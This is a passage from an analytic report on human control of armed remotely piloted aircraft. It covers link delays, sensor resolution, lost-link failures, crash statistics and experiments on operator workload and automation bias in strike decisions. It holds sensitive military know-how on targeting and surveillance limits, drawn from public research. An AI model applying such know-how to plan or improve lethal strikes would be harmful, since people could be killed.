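For a pilot with *k* equal to one per second and a reaction time of a quarter of a second, the product is 0.45 through a nearby antenna, and the overshoot is too small to matter. Through one satellite it is 1.25, which gives large swings that die out slowly. Through two satellites it is 1.75, and the pilot loses control of the aircraft by trying to correct it.

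The pilot can avoid this by correcting more gently. With a total delay of 1.25 seconds, *k* has to stay below about 0.3. Such slow corrections do no harm at 15,000 feet, but they are much more of a problem in a gust just above the runway, when an aircraft on an ordinary approach at 50 metres a second is descending 2.6 metres every second.

Real pilots do better than the equation predicts because they learn to anticipate the delay. But anticipation works badly when the delay keeps changing, and Hobbs notes that even delays of less than 0.1 seconds can affect tasks that require continuous tracking. This is why the Air Force assigned landing to a crew with a nearby antenna and later to software on the aircraft, which avoids the link delay.

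Hobbs concludes more broadly that virtually all remotely piloted aircraft need some automation, which makes their pilots supervisors. An aircraft that needed constant manual corrections would be hard to fly by satellite and could not survive a break in the link. Technology therefore does determine a part of the operator's role, though a narrow one. The delay prevents a pilot on another continent from steadying the aircraft by hand, but an air force can still choose whether a launch crew or software lands it.

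### What five pixels can show

A camera with a 1-degree field of view covers a strip about 140 metres wide at a distance of 8 kilometres. If the image is 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 11 centimetres, so a person half a metre wide spans about five pixels.

Whether five is enough depends on the task. In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, compared how well observers could make out military targets with how well they could make out patterns of dark and light bars. For an even chance of *detecting* a target, or noticing that something is there, observers needed to resolve about one pair of bars across its narrow side. They needed about four pairs to *recognise* its class, such as a person or a truck, and 6.4 to *identify* its type, such as a particular model of tank. A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each pair of bars, so Johnson's figures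 come to about 2, 8 and 13 pixels.

| Width of view at 8 km | Field of view | Pixels across a person | Task with an even chance of success | Time for a car at 50 km/h to go from centre to edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 1.0° | 5 | Detecting | 5 s |
| 80 m | 0.57° | 8 | Recognising | 2.9 s |
| 50 m | 0.36° | 13 | Identifying | 1.8 s |

In the 1-degree view, a crew will probably see that something is there but may not be able to tell from its shape that it is a person. Johnson's figures leave out movement, which helps a great deal because a person's walk distinguishes them from a goat or a bush. The figures also leave out compression, haze and vibration, which make people harder to recognize.

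Small objects are much harder to make out. At 8 kilometres, a rifle five centimetres thick is less than half a pixel across in the 1-degree view and just over one pixel in the narrowest view in the table, so a screener would have to judge mostly from posture and behaviour. Clausen's claim that screeners can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun may be true at closer range or with a stronger lens. Even Johnson's "identification" falls far short of what a strike on a named man requires, because an image of the top of his head does not show who he is at any resolution.

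Zooming in reveals more detail only up to a point, especially at night. A lens blurs fine detail in proportion to the wavelength of the light, and many night cameras use infrared with a wavelength about seven times that of visible light. At a wavelength of 4 micrometres, a lens 15 centimetres across cannot separate two points less than about 26 centimetres apart at a distance of 8 kilometres, however many pixels the camera has. A person half a metre wide is only about twice as wide as that limit.

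Zooming in also shows the operator less ground. Halving the width of the view doubles the number of pixels across a person but cuts the visible area to a quarter. In the 50-metre view, a car at the centre can leave the picture in 1.8 seconds, so with a delay of 1.5 seconds the operator has almost no time to follow it by hand.

To comply with the law of armed conflict, a crew needs both a narrow and a wide view. Distinction requires the crew to identify what it is aiming at, which takes a narrow view. The crew also needs a wide view to judge proportionality, because if it looks only at a 50-metre strip around a house, it will miss children in a playground 60 metres away. Crews can alternate between the two views but can't use both at once. A second aircraft or camera would help, provided that somebody is free to watch it.

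### When the link breaks

Hobbs divides a lost link into three stages. In the first, the aircraft continues with the last command it received while an onboard timer measures the interruption. Many breaks last only milliseconds, so an aircraft that turned for home every time would be useless. In the second stage, which begins if the timer runs out, the aircraft starts its emergency mission. In the third, the link returns, and the pilot has to make sure that any changes made to the controls during the break do not cause a sudden movement.

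Each stage has its own dangers. During the first, any command could be the last the aircraft receives, so a turn towards a mountain that was meant to be brief may become permanent. The timer can also cause problems. One pilot's aircraft kept losing its link and turning back, which wasted fuel, so the pilot set the timer to just short of the mission's length. This saved fuel, but the aircraft would have flown on for hours after a real failure.

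In the second stage, the danger is an out-of-date emergency mission, which pilots may have to revise as often as every ten minutes. Another of Hobbs's pilots describes a flight on which nobody had done so. For a time, if the link had been lost, the aircraft would have flown into high ground on its way to the next point on the route. Shively and colleagues rightly call handovers a time of particular risk, but in this case the crew taking over noticed the mistake during the handover.

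A crew can also cut itself off from its aircraft by accident, which a pilot in a cockpit cannot do. Hobbs's examples are flying behind a hill, choosing the wrong frequency, unplugging a cable and letting a screen lock. He knew of no research into how often people cause such breaks. Enemies can also jam the link, and friendly equipment sometimes disrupts it.

On 13 June 2021 a Reaper was accelerating for take-off at a base in the Middle East or a neighbouring region. It was pulling to the left, and the pilot was steering it back when the downlink failed. Above 50 knots, the Reaper's software continues a take-off by itself if it no longer detects a signal from the control station. It did so, and the aircraft, still pulling left, ran off the runway, hit a sign and caught fire. According to AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, the cause was interference from another aircraft that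 a crew had switched on nearby.

A Predator over Iraq did the opposite when an electrical fault cut off all its communications. It began a routine to end the flight, shut down its own engine and spun into the ground, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Both aircraft were following decisions that people had made beforehand, much as the West Point drone was when its operator failed to answer. No default suits every emergency, so a pilot needs to know which one the software will follow.

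Even a working autopilot needs accurate data to control an aircraft. In 2013 a Reaper's satellite and inertial navigation failed and gave the autopilot false information about the aircraft's orientation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash*, the crew had started the emergency checklist when the aircraft also lost its data link.

### Levers, menus and consoles

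Many control stations made the aircraft harder to control than the data link did. Shively and colleagues say some would not meet the design standards for a cockpit. One of Merlin's pilots complains of having to search through menus with a keyboard and trackball for controls that would be physical switches in an ordinary aircraft.

The best-known example is the 2006 crash in Arizona of a Predator B, the maker's name for the Reaper, on a civilian border patrol. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, attributes the crash to a failure of the displays and a botched transfer of control from one console to the other. The second console had a lever that adjusted the camera when the console was used to work the sensor, but controlled the engine's fuel supply once the pilot moved there. Nobody had matched its position to that of the lever at the first console,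 so the engine stopped.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Doomed Reaper* describes a similar problem with another throttle. A pilot skipped parts of the preflight checklist and so missed that the throttle was wrongly configured. When a different pilot later moved it to change altitude, the engine went into reverse thrust.

In February 2024 another Reaper crashed in Africa just after an automatic take-off. The pilot should have pushed the throttle to 100 per cent once the take-off began, but did not. This made no difference while the software was flying the aircraft, but when the pilot switched to manual control, earlier than intended, the engine responded to the throttle setting and lost power, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*. A simulator test suggested that the pilot had 18 seconds to push the throttle forward. Air & Space Forces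 Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* quotes the investigators' view that the pilot should have identified the problem before making an emergency radio call.

That criticism is fair, but a pilot in a cockpit would probably have felt and heard the loss of power immediately, and a lever that followed the engine's actual setting would have prevented the problem. Eighteen seconds was plenty of time only for someone who understood what the software had just stopped doing, which is a reason to treat time and understanding as separate tests of control.

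### How often people are to blame

Early remotely piloted aircraft crashed far more often than crewed ones. Hobbs cites crash rates for some types in the early 2000s that were 30 to 300 times the rate for private and other general aviation. By 2015 the Air Force was losing 4.0 Reapers per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 0.41 crewed aircraft. Hobbs trusts counts of destroyed aircraft more than counts of accidents, because services define accidents differently and do not report all the minor ones.

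Some of the remaining gap exists because air forces choose to accept a higher risk of losing an aircraft when nobody is aboard. They can use a single engine, cheaper parts and fewer backups, and they can ditch an aircraft that they would otherwise try hard to save.

Estimates of how many accidents involve human error vary widely. Aviation Today's *Input/Output* (2005) cites a Pentagon figure of 17 per cent and figures of 34 to 51 per cent from other studies. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, from the American civil aviation authority's medical institute, gives 21 to 68 per cent depending on the type of aircraft. For most types, equipment failure was a more common cause than human error.

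In the best-known study, published in 2006, Air Force doctor Anthony Tvaryanas and two colleagues reviewed 221 accidents from all the American services between 1994 and 2003 and found human factors in 133 of them. *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) covers later Predator and Reaper accidents.

| Study | Sample | Share involving human factors |
|---|---|---|
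| Pentagon reliability study, 2003 | Military unmanned aircraft | 17% |
| Civil aviation medical institute | Several military types | 21% to 68%, by type |
| Tvaryanas and two colleagues, 2006 | 221 accidents, all services, 1994–2003 | 60% (79% for the Air Force) |
| Taranto | 149 Air Force Predator and Reaper accidents, 2006–2011 | 59% |

The last two studies use the same method, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It is based on the psychologist James Reason's idea that accidents happen when weaknesses at several levels of an organisation coincide. A coder reads the investigation and marks which problems on a long list were present. The list has four levels: what people did, the conditions they worked in, how others supervised them, and what the organisation had decided.

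This makes "human factors" a very broad category. Of Taranto's 88 human-error accidents, 48 belonged to flying operations, 35 belonged to logistics and maintenance, and five were miscellaneous. Counting only the 48 lowers the share attributed to human error from 59 per cent to 32 per cent.

The August 2025 engine failure shows that the classification of a crash can depend on which findings a researcher counts. The investigators blamed a chafed wire inside the fuel control unit and found no evidence that planning or supervision had contributed. Yet they listed three human-factors codes as relevant, including one for inadequate planning or briefing. A researcher who counts causes would classify the crash as a mechanical failure, while one who counts any human-factors code would classify it as human error.

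Coders also disagree with one another. Taranto had two specialists recode 12 of the 88 accidents and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If these are 80 and 60 per cent, kappa is 0.5. The two specialists agreed with each other perfectly on the four broad levels, but each scored only 0.53 against the original investigators. On the 20 narrower categories, they scored 0.67 and 0.59 against the investigators. These scores are respectable for research of this kind, but the check used only accidents already in the human-error group, so it doesn't show how reliably anyone can sort accidents into that group.

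A rising share of accidents caused by human error need not mean that crews are getting worse. If a fleet has 40 accidents from engine failure and 20 from crew error, crew error accounts for one third of them. If better engines cut the engine-failure accidents to 10, that share rises to two thirds, even though crews make as many mistakes as before. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports a significant increase in the number of human-error accidents, while equipment failures still cause most of the Army's losses.

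### One control station, two aircraft

The Air Force flew the Predator and the Reaper from the same type of control station, with the same pool of pilots. *Impact of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Type on Operations* (Tvaryanas and Maupin, 2013) treated this as a natural experiment. If the aircraft determines which errors crews make, crews should make different errors with each one. The Reaper is much heavier and faster, so there was reason to expect a difference.

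They used the same 88 accidents as Taranto, 69 with Predators and 19 with Reapers, and found that the type of aircraft did not help to predict the type of error, but problems with the design of the control station did. According to their model, in accidents without the other problems it includes, a design problem raised the chance of a misperception from about 3 per cent to 20 per cent, and the chance of an error of judgement from about 17 per cent to 39 per cent.

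The result fits the comparison between the Army and the Air Force, which flew nearly identical aircraft but gave their operators very different jobs. The design of the control station seems to affect a remote pilot's work more than the shape of the aircraft does. The result also suggests that designers can do more to improve human control than the fixed delay of a satellite link might imply.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, however. Nineteen Reaper accidents are too few to rule out a moderate difference, as Tvaryanas and Maupin acknowledge. The design effects are also very uncertain. The best estimate is that a design problem multiplies the odds of misperception by 7.7, but the plausible range is 2 to 31. The same investigators also coded both the error and its background. An investigator who has concluded that a pilot misread the screen is likely to blame the screen too, so the coding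 may account for some of the link between design problems and misperception.

The aircraft did differ in when their accidents happened. According to Taranto, 13 of the 19 Reaper accidents occurred during landing, but only 24 of the 69 Predator accidents did. Over half of the Predator accidents happened en route, and nearly half involved logistics or maintenance. Crews landed both aircraft by hand in those years, so automatic landing has since removed the task that caused most of the Reaper's human-error accidents. The 2024 crash in Africa suggests that some of the risk has moved to the moment when software returns control to the crew.

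An earlier study of Predators, *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008), covers 95 accidents and lesser incidents. It attributes 57 per cent of those involving the crew to errors of situation awareness, meaning that the crew misunderstood what was happening. One would expect such errors from people who cannot feel or hear their aircraft, though pilots in cockpits make them too.

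Recent investigations also found equipment faults, with crew error in some cases but not others. After a Reaper crashed in Romania in July 2022, investigators criticised the launch crew's "channelized attention", or fixation on one thing, and its basic airmanship. But the control systems had begun to malfunction shortly after take-off, according to Air Force Times' *Pilot error blamed for July 2022 crash of Air Force Reaper* (2023). In California in January 2023, a contractor's pilot missed a fault during the preflight check and later lost the link too close to the runway. Air Combat Command says the sensor operator also failed to call out the lift-off speed. In December 2024, a crew in Missouri ditched a Reaper in the Mediterranean after its engine failed, and investigators found no error by either crew member, according to Task & Purpose.

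### Why accident records reveal little about targeting

None of this shows how well crews choose targets. Taranto, like Tvaryanas and Maupin, included an accident only if it caused at least $20,000 in damage, so a Reaper that strikes the wrong house and lands undamaged does not appear in those figures. Armed forces investigate misread video in strikes separately. There is no obvious way to estimate one kind of error from the other, since a pilot who lands badly may be very good at spotting children in a yard.

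Crashes are also easier to detect and investigate than mistaken strikes. A crashed aircraft leaves data behind even if its wreckage is out of reach. After the August 2025 engine failure, General Atomics studied the aircraft's data logs and reproduced the sudden loss of fuel in its laboratory. A crew that kills the wrong man may be able to check its judgement only against the video that misled it. If nobody on the ground reports the mistake, or nobody believes the report, the strike may be recorded as a success.

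## Simulator and laboratory experiments on attention, workload and trust in automation

In a simulator, the experimenter knows the correct decision, which nobody does in most real strikes. Experimenters can cancel a target halfway through a mission, or make a machine give false advice, and count how many participants fire anyway. These experiments are less realistic because most participants were students, cadets or members of the public, and no lives depended on their decisions.

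The experiments also mostly concern a job that Reaper crews only partly do today. In many of them, one person supervises several aircraft or judges a machine's suggestions, whereas two people normally operate a single Reaper.

### How many aircraft one person can handle

"Fan-out" is the number of vehicles that one operator can manage. The usual estimate comes from work on ground robots and needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore its performance.

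fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If each aircraft can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of work, one operator can handle seven, because there is time to attend to six others while the first flies unattended.

This assumes that help always arrives at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time an aircraft spends waiting (WT):

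fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, each aircraft takes up 40 seconds instead of 20, and the estimate falls from seven to four. An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one, since people can solve only one complex problem at a time. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

Both formulas give upper limits. In the first example, an operator with seven aircraft would be busy for the whole of every 140 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Seventy per cent of 140 seconds is 98 seconds, which is enough for only four aircraft, even if none of them ever has to wait for attention.

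To measure waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were serving officers or in officer training, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated a drone on real missions. After about two hours of training they flew two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. Each person used one of four displays:

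- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including the waits cut the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The cut was smallest for the software that fired by itself, but even that much automation did not remove the problem, because operators still had to realise that an aircraft needed attention.

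Operators performed worst with the display that gave warnings and suggestions, although its designers had meant it to relieve them. They became absorbed in smoothing out busy periods that might never come and neglected what their aircraft were doing at the time. Overloaded operators coped in different ways. One man looked after two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent an aircraft through a defended area.

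Only three people used each display, which is a very small group, and the experiment's measure of awareness is debatable. If an aircraft had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, the software recorded a failure to notice, though some operators may have been thinking. Every operator managed four aircraft, so the capacities were calculated from performance with four rather than tested directly. With more aircraft, queues would presumably lengthen and waiting times would grow.

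The formula also leaves out the quality of decisions. An operator who approves every strike without reading the request has a very short interaction time and therefore a high fan-out, so it is dangerous for a commander to maximise fan-out to save on staff.

Tests with other aircraft suggest similarly low limits. *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, from the Naval Postgraduate School, reports that five of six operators violated airspace when managing more than one ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. They also overlooked faults and complained of tunnel vision when two things went wrong at once. A consultant quoted in Aerospace America said that more than four aircraft looked problematic in civil tests at NASA's Langley centre, though one of the researchers cautioned against applying the results everywhere.

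The number of aircraft one operator can control depends on how long each can be left alone, so it is not a fixed property of the human mind. During a strike on a moving vehicle, this neglect time is close to zero and the formula gives one aircraft per operator. This supports the General Atomics arrangement, in which a pilot looking after several aircraft hands one to a dedicated crew when a strike is likely. A pilot who directs uncrewed jets from a fighter cockpit has even less attention to spare, because they must also fly the fighter.

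### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Long surveillance flights have the opposite problem, low workload. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, describes an experiment designed to be boring. Participants spent four hours supervising four uncrewed vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets, and one became detectable each hour. The software prompted participants to decide on its plans every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

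Thirty-nine people took part in groups of three, and 30 produced usable data. Their average age was 23, and 43 per cent had military experience. Each had a spare screen with internet access, and they could bring books and phones, eat, and talk to one another. Cameras recorded them throughout.

On average, participants gave the task their full attention 34 per cent of the time and partial attention (while eating or chatting, for example) another 22 per cent. They did not attend to it for the remaining 44 per cent. Full attention declined from hour to hour.

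The task required less than five minutes of work in four hours, but participants did about 27 minutes, mostly by asking for new plans and searches without being prompted. They did about the same amount whether the software prompted them every 10 minutes or every 30, so Hart could not test how different levels of low workload affect performance. People who interacted more with the system tended to find and destroy targets faster, but their vehicles tracked targets less well, probably because the frequent new instructions interrupted software that was working adequately without them.

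*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) appears to report the same experiment and examines the best performers. The top scorer was attentive for most of the session. The second-highest scorer was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only 1 per cent less, because he kept returning to the screen to check whether the software needed input. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time.

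This result is reassuring only for tasks that can wait until the operator next looks at the screen. The software kept the vehicles flying and alerted the volunteers when they needed to make a decision. A Reaper's sensor operator watching a doorway gets no such alert when a child walks through it, and the child may be in view for only four seconds and gone before the operator looks up from a phone. Air forces can forbid phones and rotate crews, but the volunteers endured just one dull afternoon, for $125 and the chance of a prize, while crews do this for years, on flights at least three times as long.

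Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested one remedy for boredom in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, using sounds to draw operators' attention back to the screen. Each participant did one four-hour session with the alerts and one without. According to a summary by Cummings (2013), a co-author, the alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted much of the time, but possibly unsuitable for those who could concentrate anyway. An air force using such alerts would probably have to adjust them to the person, or to what that person was doing at the time.

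### Waiting for consent or acting unless vetoed

Software that has worked out what to do can wait for a person to agree (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) or go ahead unless the person objects (level 6). In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared both with manual control in a simulated search for targets with up to four aircraft, and also varied how reliable the software's advice was. Operators performed best and understood the situation best when the software waited for their consent. Cummings and Mitchell point out in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that this advantage did not reappear in a later study by Ruff and other colleagues. They also object that both studies used a single level of automation for the whole mission, which makes it hard to tell which task benefited.

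One paper uses the experiment with 12 people and four displays to examine strikes on the wrong targets. A commander occasionally cancelled a target by chat message, but the aircraft would still attack it if the operator missed the message or failed to connect it with the imminent strike. Participants destroyed one wrong target in a nominal 24 chances during the easier session, and seven in a nominal 36, or about one in five, during the harder session.

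In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report that the veto group, whose computer acted unless the operator objected, did best on several measures of performance. This group also had the least to do and was the best at answering questions about what was going on, but its aircraft destroyed friendly targets more often. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, with operators letting the computer fire without checking its actions against the latest orders. They doubt that a veto is suitable for releasing weapons.

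The experiment is weak evidence for their advice. Eight mistakes among four groups of three people are far too few to show a difference between displays, and the group with only a table of times and targets also made more mistakes than the two groups that used a timeline and fired by hand. Simple arithmetic supports the advice better. Suppose an operator examines 80 per cent of the software's requests and spots nine out of ten wrong targets among those. The outcome for the other 20 per cent depends on the rule and on how the operator behaves when too busy to look.

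| Requests the operator doesn't examine | Wrong strikes per 100 wrong requests, consent rule | Wrong strikes per 100 wrong requests, veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operator gives no answer | 8 | 28 |
| Operator approves without looking | 28 | 28 |

Requiring consent is much safer if a busy operator does not answer requests, but no safer if the operator clicks "yes". In the first case, 20 out of every 100 correct requests also lapse because they go unanswered. A consent rule would not have prevented the deaths in the West Point story if the operator had learned from months of reliable alerts to press the button first.

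### Following a machine that guesses

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examines how readily people accept a robot's advice. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One picture was then shown again without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions warned that mistakes could kill children.

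The robot first told participants that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. It then contradicted them at random half the time, regardless of who was right.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests they took the exercise seriously. They were also somewhat less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, so they were still using their own judgment to some extent.

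The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, whether it was a life-sized machine or a projection had no effect on how many people followed it. Online, people changed 68 per cent of the answers that a talking humanoid disputed, and 65 per cent of those disputed by a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, an experiment with 32 volunteers who guided simulated aircraft past enemy fire, found that presentation did affect trust, at least when the adviser had a rank as well as a manner. It measured trust by whether people accepted, rejected or ignored the advice.

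It is fair to call Holbrook's result "overtrust", because the online participants had no grounds for believing the robot was more able than they were. Nobody ever told them whether they or the robot had been right. Switching did make sense given what they believed, since they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If two advisers make independent mistakes, it is rational to follow the one who is more often right, so someone who is 60 per cent sure of an answer should give it up when contradicted by a machine they believe to be 70 per cent accurate.

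Real crews also often don't learn whether they were right, since a strike on the wrong person may be recorded as a success. But they usually have something to look at when they decide. Holbrook's participants could not check the robot's claim because the symbol had vanished, and they had only a memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble military procedures. It shows how people respond to advice when they have almost no evidence of their own.

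### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz, who developed one of the main definitions of meaningful human control with Scharre, later ran a larger experiment with Lauren Kahn in which people could check the advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* reports their 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the adviser was right and whether it had finished its testing.

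According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the relationship between people's knowledge of AI and their reliance on it resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident and more knowledge corrects this. People also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested.

In May 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where all three features were visible, the estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice was 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their minds when the AI was well tested as when it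 was still in testing, but this made little difference to the young civilians.

The experiment can't establish that military training caused the difference between the groups. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets answered three years after the civilians and knew more about AI. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent right in practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the civilians, where guessing would have scored about 50. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain it.

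Kahn and colleagues also report a high rate of the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice, at about 45 per cent for both groups. This figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and keeping an answer that the AI has just confirmed is not aversion. The 702 participants each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, which comes to roughly 1,580 rounds, almost exactly the number in the analysis.

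Aversion to automation can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overruled it. A remedy that only made operators more suspicious of machines could cause more such accidents.

The experiment covers only cases where people follow wrong advice. The other form of automation bias, failing to act because the machine gave no warning, may be more dangerous for a drone crew. If software draws boxes around the people it finds in a video but misses a child lying in the shade, the screen shows no suggestion for the crew to question.

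### Serving personnel and current AI

The US Air Force has begun testing AI planning tools with its own people in the DASH exercises. *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the second exercise, in 2025, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it. In the third, the software was up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods (Breaking Defense, 2026). Evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best system's plans viable and tactically valid, and at least one system made fewer errors than the human planners.

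These results show that a person's plan can't be assumed to be safer than a machine's. They come from the service running the programme, and the 97 per cent figure is for the best of several systems, but the advantage in speed is too large for these limitations to explain.

They leave open whether people would catch the remaining 3 per cent. A team that used to compare three plans would now have 90. At 20 seconds each, just reading them would take half an hour, which would use up the time the software had saved. In practice the team will look at the few plans the software ranks highest, and so leave part of the decision to the ranking. Wood's term "will-offloading" describes this well.

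### What might help

Explaining a machine's reasoning can increase misplaced trust in it instead of reducing it. A 2025 review of research on automation bias by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that this could happen when explanations were too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs made people examine the advice and verify it independently. A box that reads "weapon detected, 94 per cent" may be a harmful explanation, because it sounds like evidence but gives the operator nothing to check.

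Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, or to show it only when they ask. Such measures reduced overreliance on AI in an experiment by Buçinca and others, cited by Holbrook and colleagues, but its participants were planning healthy meals, a task very different from choosing targets. Holbrook's own results give reason for caution, since every participant committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. Forcing people to decide first is unlikely to help much if they have little to base the decision on. A delay that lets a crew look at the house from another angle is more promising than one that only gives them longer to look at the same frame.

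The evidence from the cadets suggests that training helps but does not prove it. Training would probably have to include experience of the machine being wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Planting mistakes in a live system would be reckless, but instructors can plant them in a simulator and tell crews afterwards which ones they missed.

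### When an approval step adds judgement

Requiring an operator to approve strikes proposed by software is useful if the wrong strikes this prevents outweigh the right ones it blocks. Let *w* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong proposals the operator rejects, and *f* the share of right proposals the operator rejects. Out of 100 proposals, the operator prevents 100 · *w* · *d* wrong strikes and blocks 100 · (1 − *w*) · *f* right ones.

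If software proposes 100 strikes and 10 are wrong, an operator who catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the good proposals prevents six wrong strikes and loses four or five right ones. If only one proposal in 100 is wrong, the same operator prevents an average of 0.6 wrong strikes and loses about five right ones. Requiring the operator's approval is then worthwhile only if a wrong strike is at least eight times as bad as a missed opportunity. If the operator has grown complacent and catches only 20 per cent of errors, a wrong strike must be about 25 times as bad.

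Many people would accept either ratio for a strike on a house in a town, but not for a ship under missile attack. Better software therefore weakens the case for human approval much sooner in some tasks than in others. Where approval remains, better software makes the operator's ability to spot rare errors more important.

That ability depends mostly on having evidence that the machine didn't supply. A Reaper crew that has watched a courtyard all morning can notice that the "armed man" is the one who was carrying a spade earlier. Someone who receives only an alert with a cropped picture and a label can only decide whether to trust the label, so their approval of a strike adds very little.

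The limits these experiments found on doing two things at once almost certainly apply to trained crews, since experience shortens each task but does not let anyone read two screens at the same time. The loss of attention over hours probably applies too, though the share of time students spent on their phones is a poor guide to behaviour in a squadron. The trust figures are the least transferable. Trained crews should be harder to mislead than Holbrook's volunteers because they know their task, work in pairs and are accountable for the result, and the cadets' results also suggest this.

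One difference has the opposite effect. The experimental machines were wrong about half the time, far more often than any system an air force would knowingly field. A crew whose software has been right for six months has good reason to stop checking it. A convincing test would show serving crews hours of realistic video, with software that made one plausible mistake in several hundred labels, and measure how many of the mistakes they caught.

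## Interviews, observation and health surveys of crews

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, remote crews know that somebody may die. Researchers have interviewed crews, watched them at work and examined their medical records to find out how this affects them. Much of the research responds to a suspicion that crews kill too easily because they are far away.

### The moral-distance thesis

According to the moral-distance thesis, physical distance and screens make killing easier because they hide the victim's humanity. Before anyone armed a drone, Dave Grossman, a US Army psychologist, argued that soldiers find killing harder the closer they are to the victim. He found nobody who had refused to kill, or suffered psychiatric trauma from killing, at ranges where the attacker needs binoculars, radar or a camera to see the enemy. Critics later applied the idea to drone crews. Laurie Calhoun wrote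 that the crews learn to kill "in the manner of sociopaths", and Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, warned of a "PlayStation mentality".

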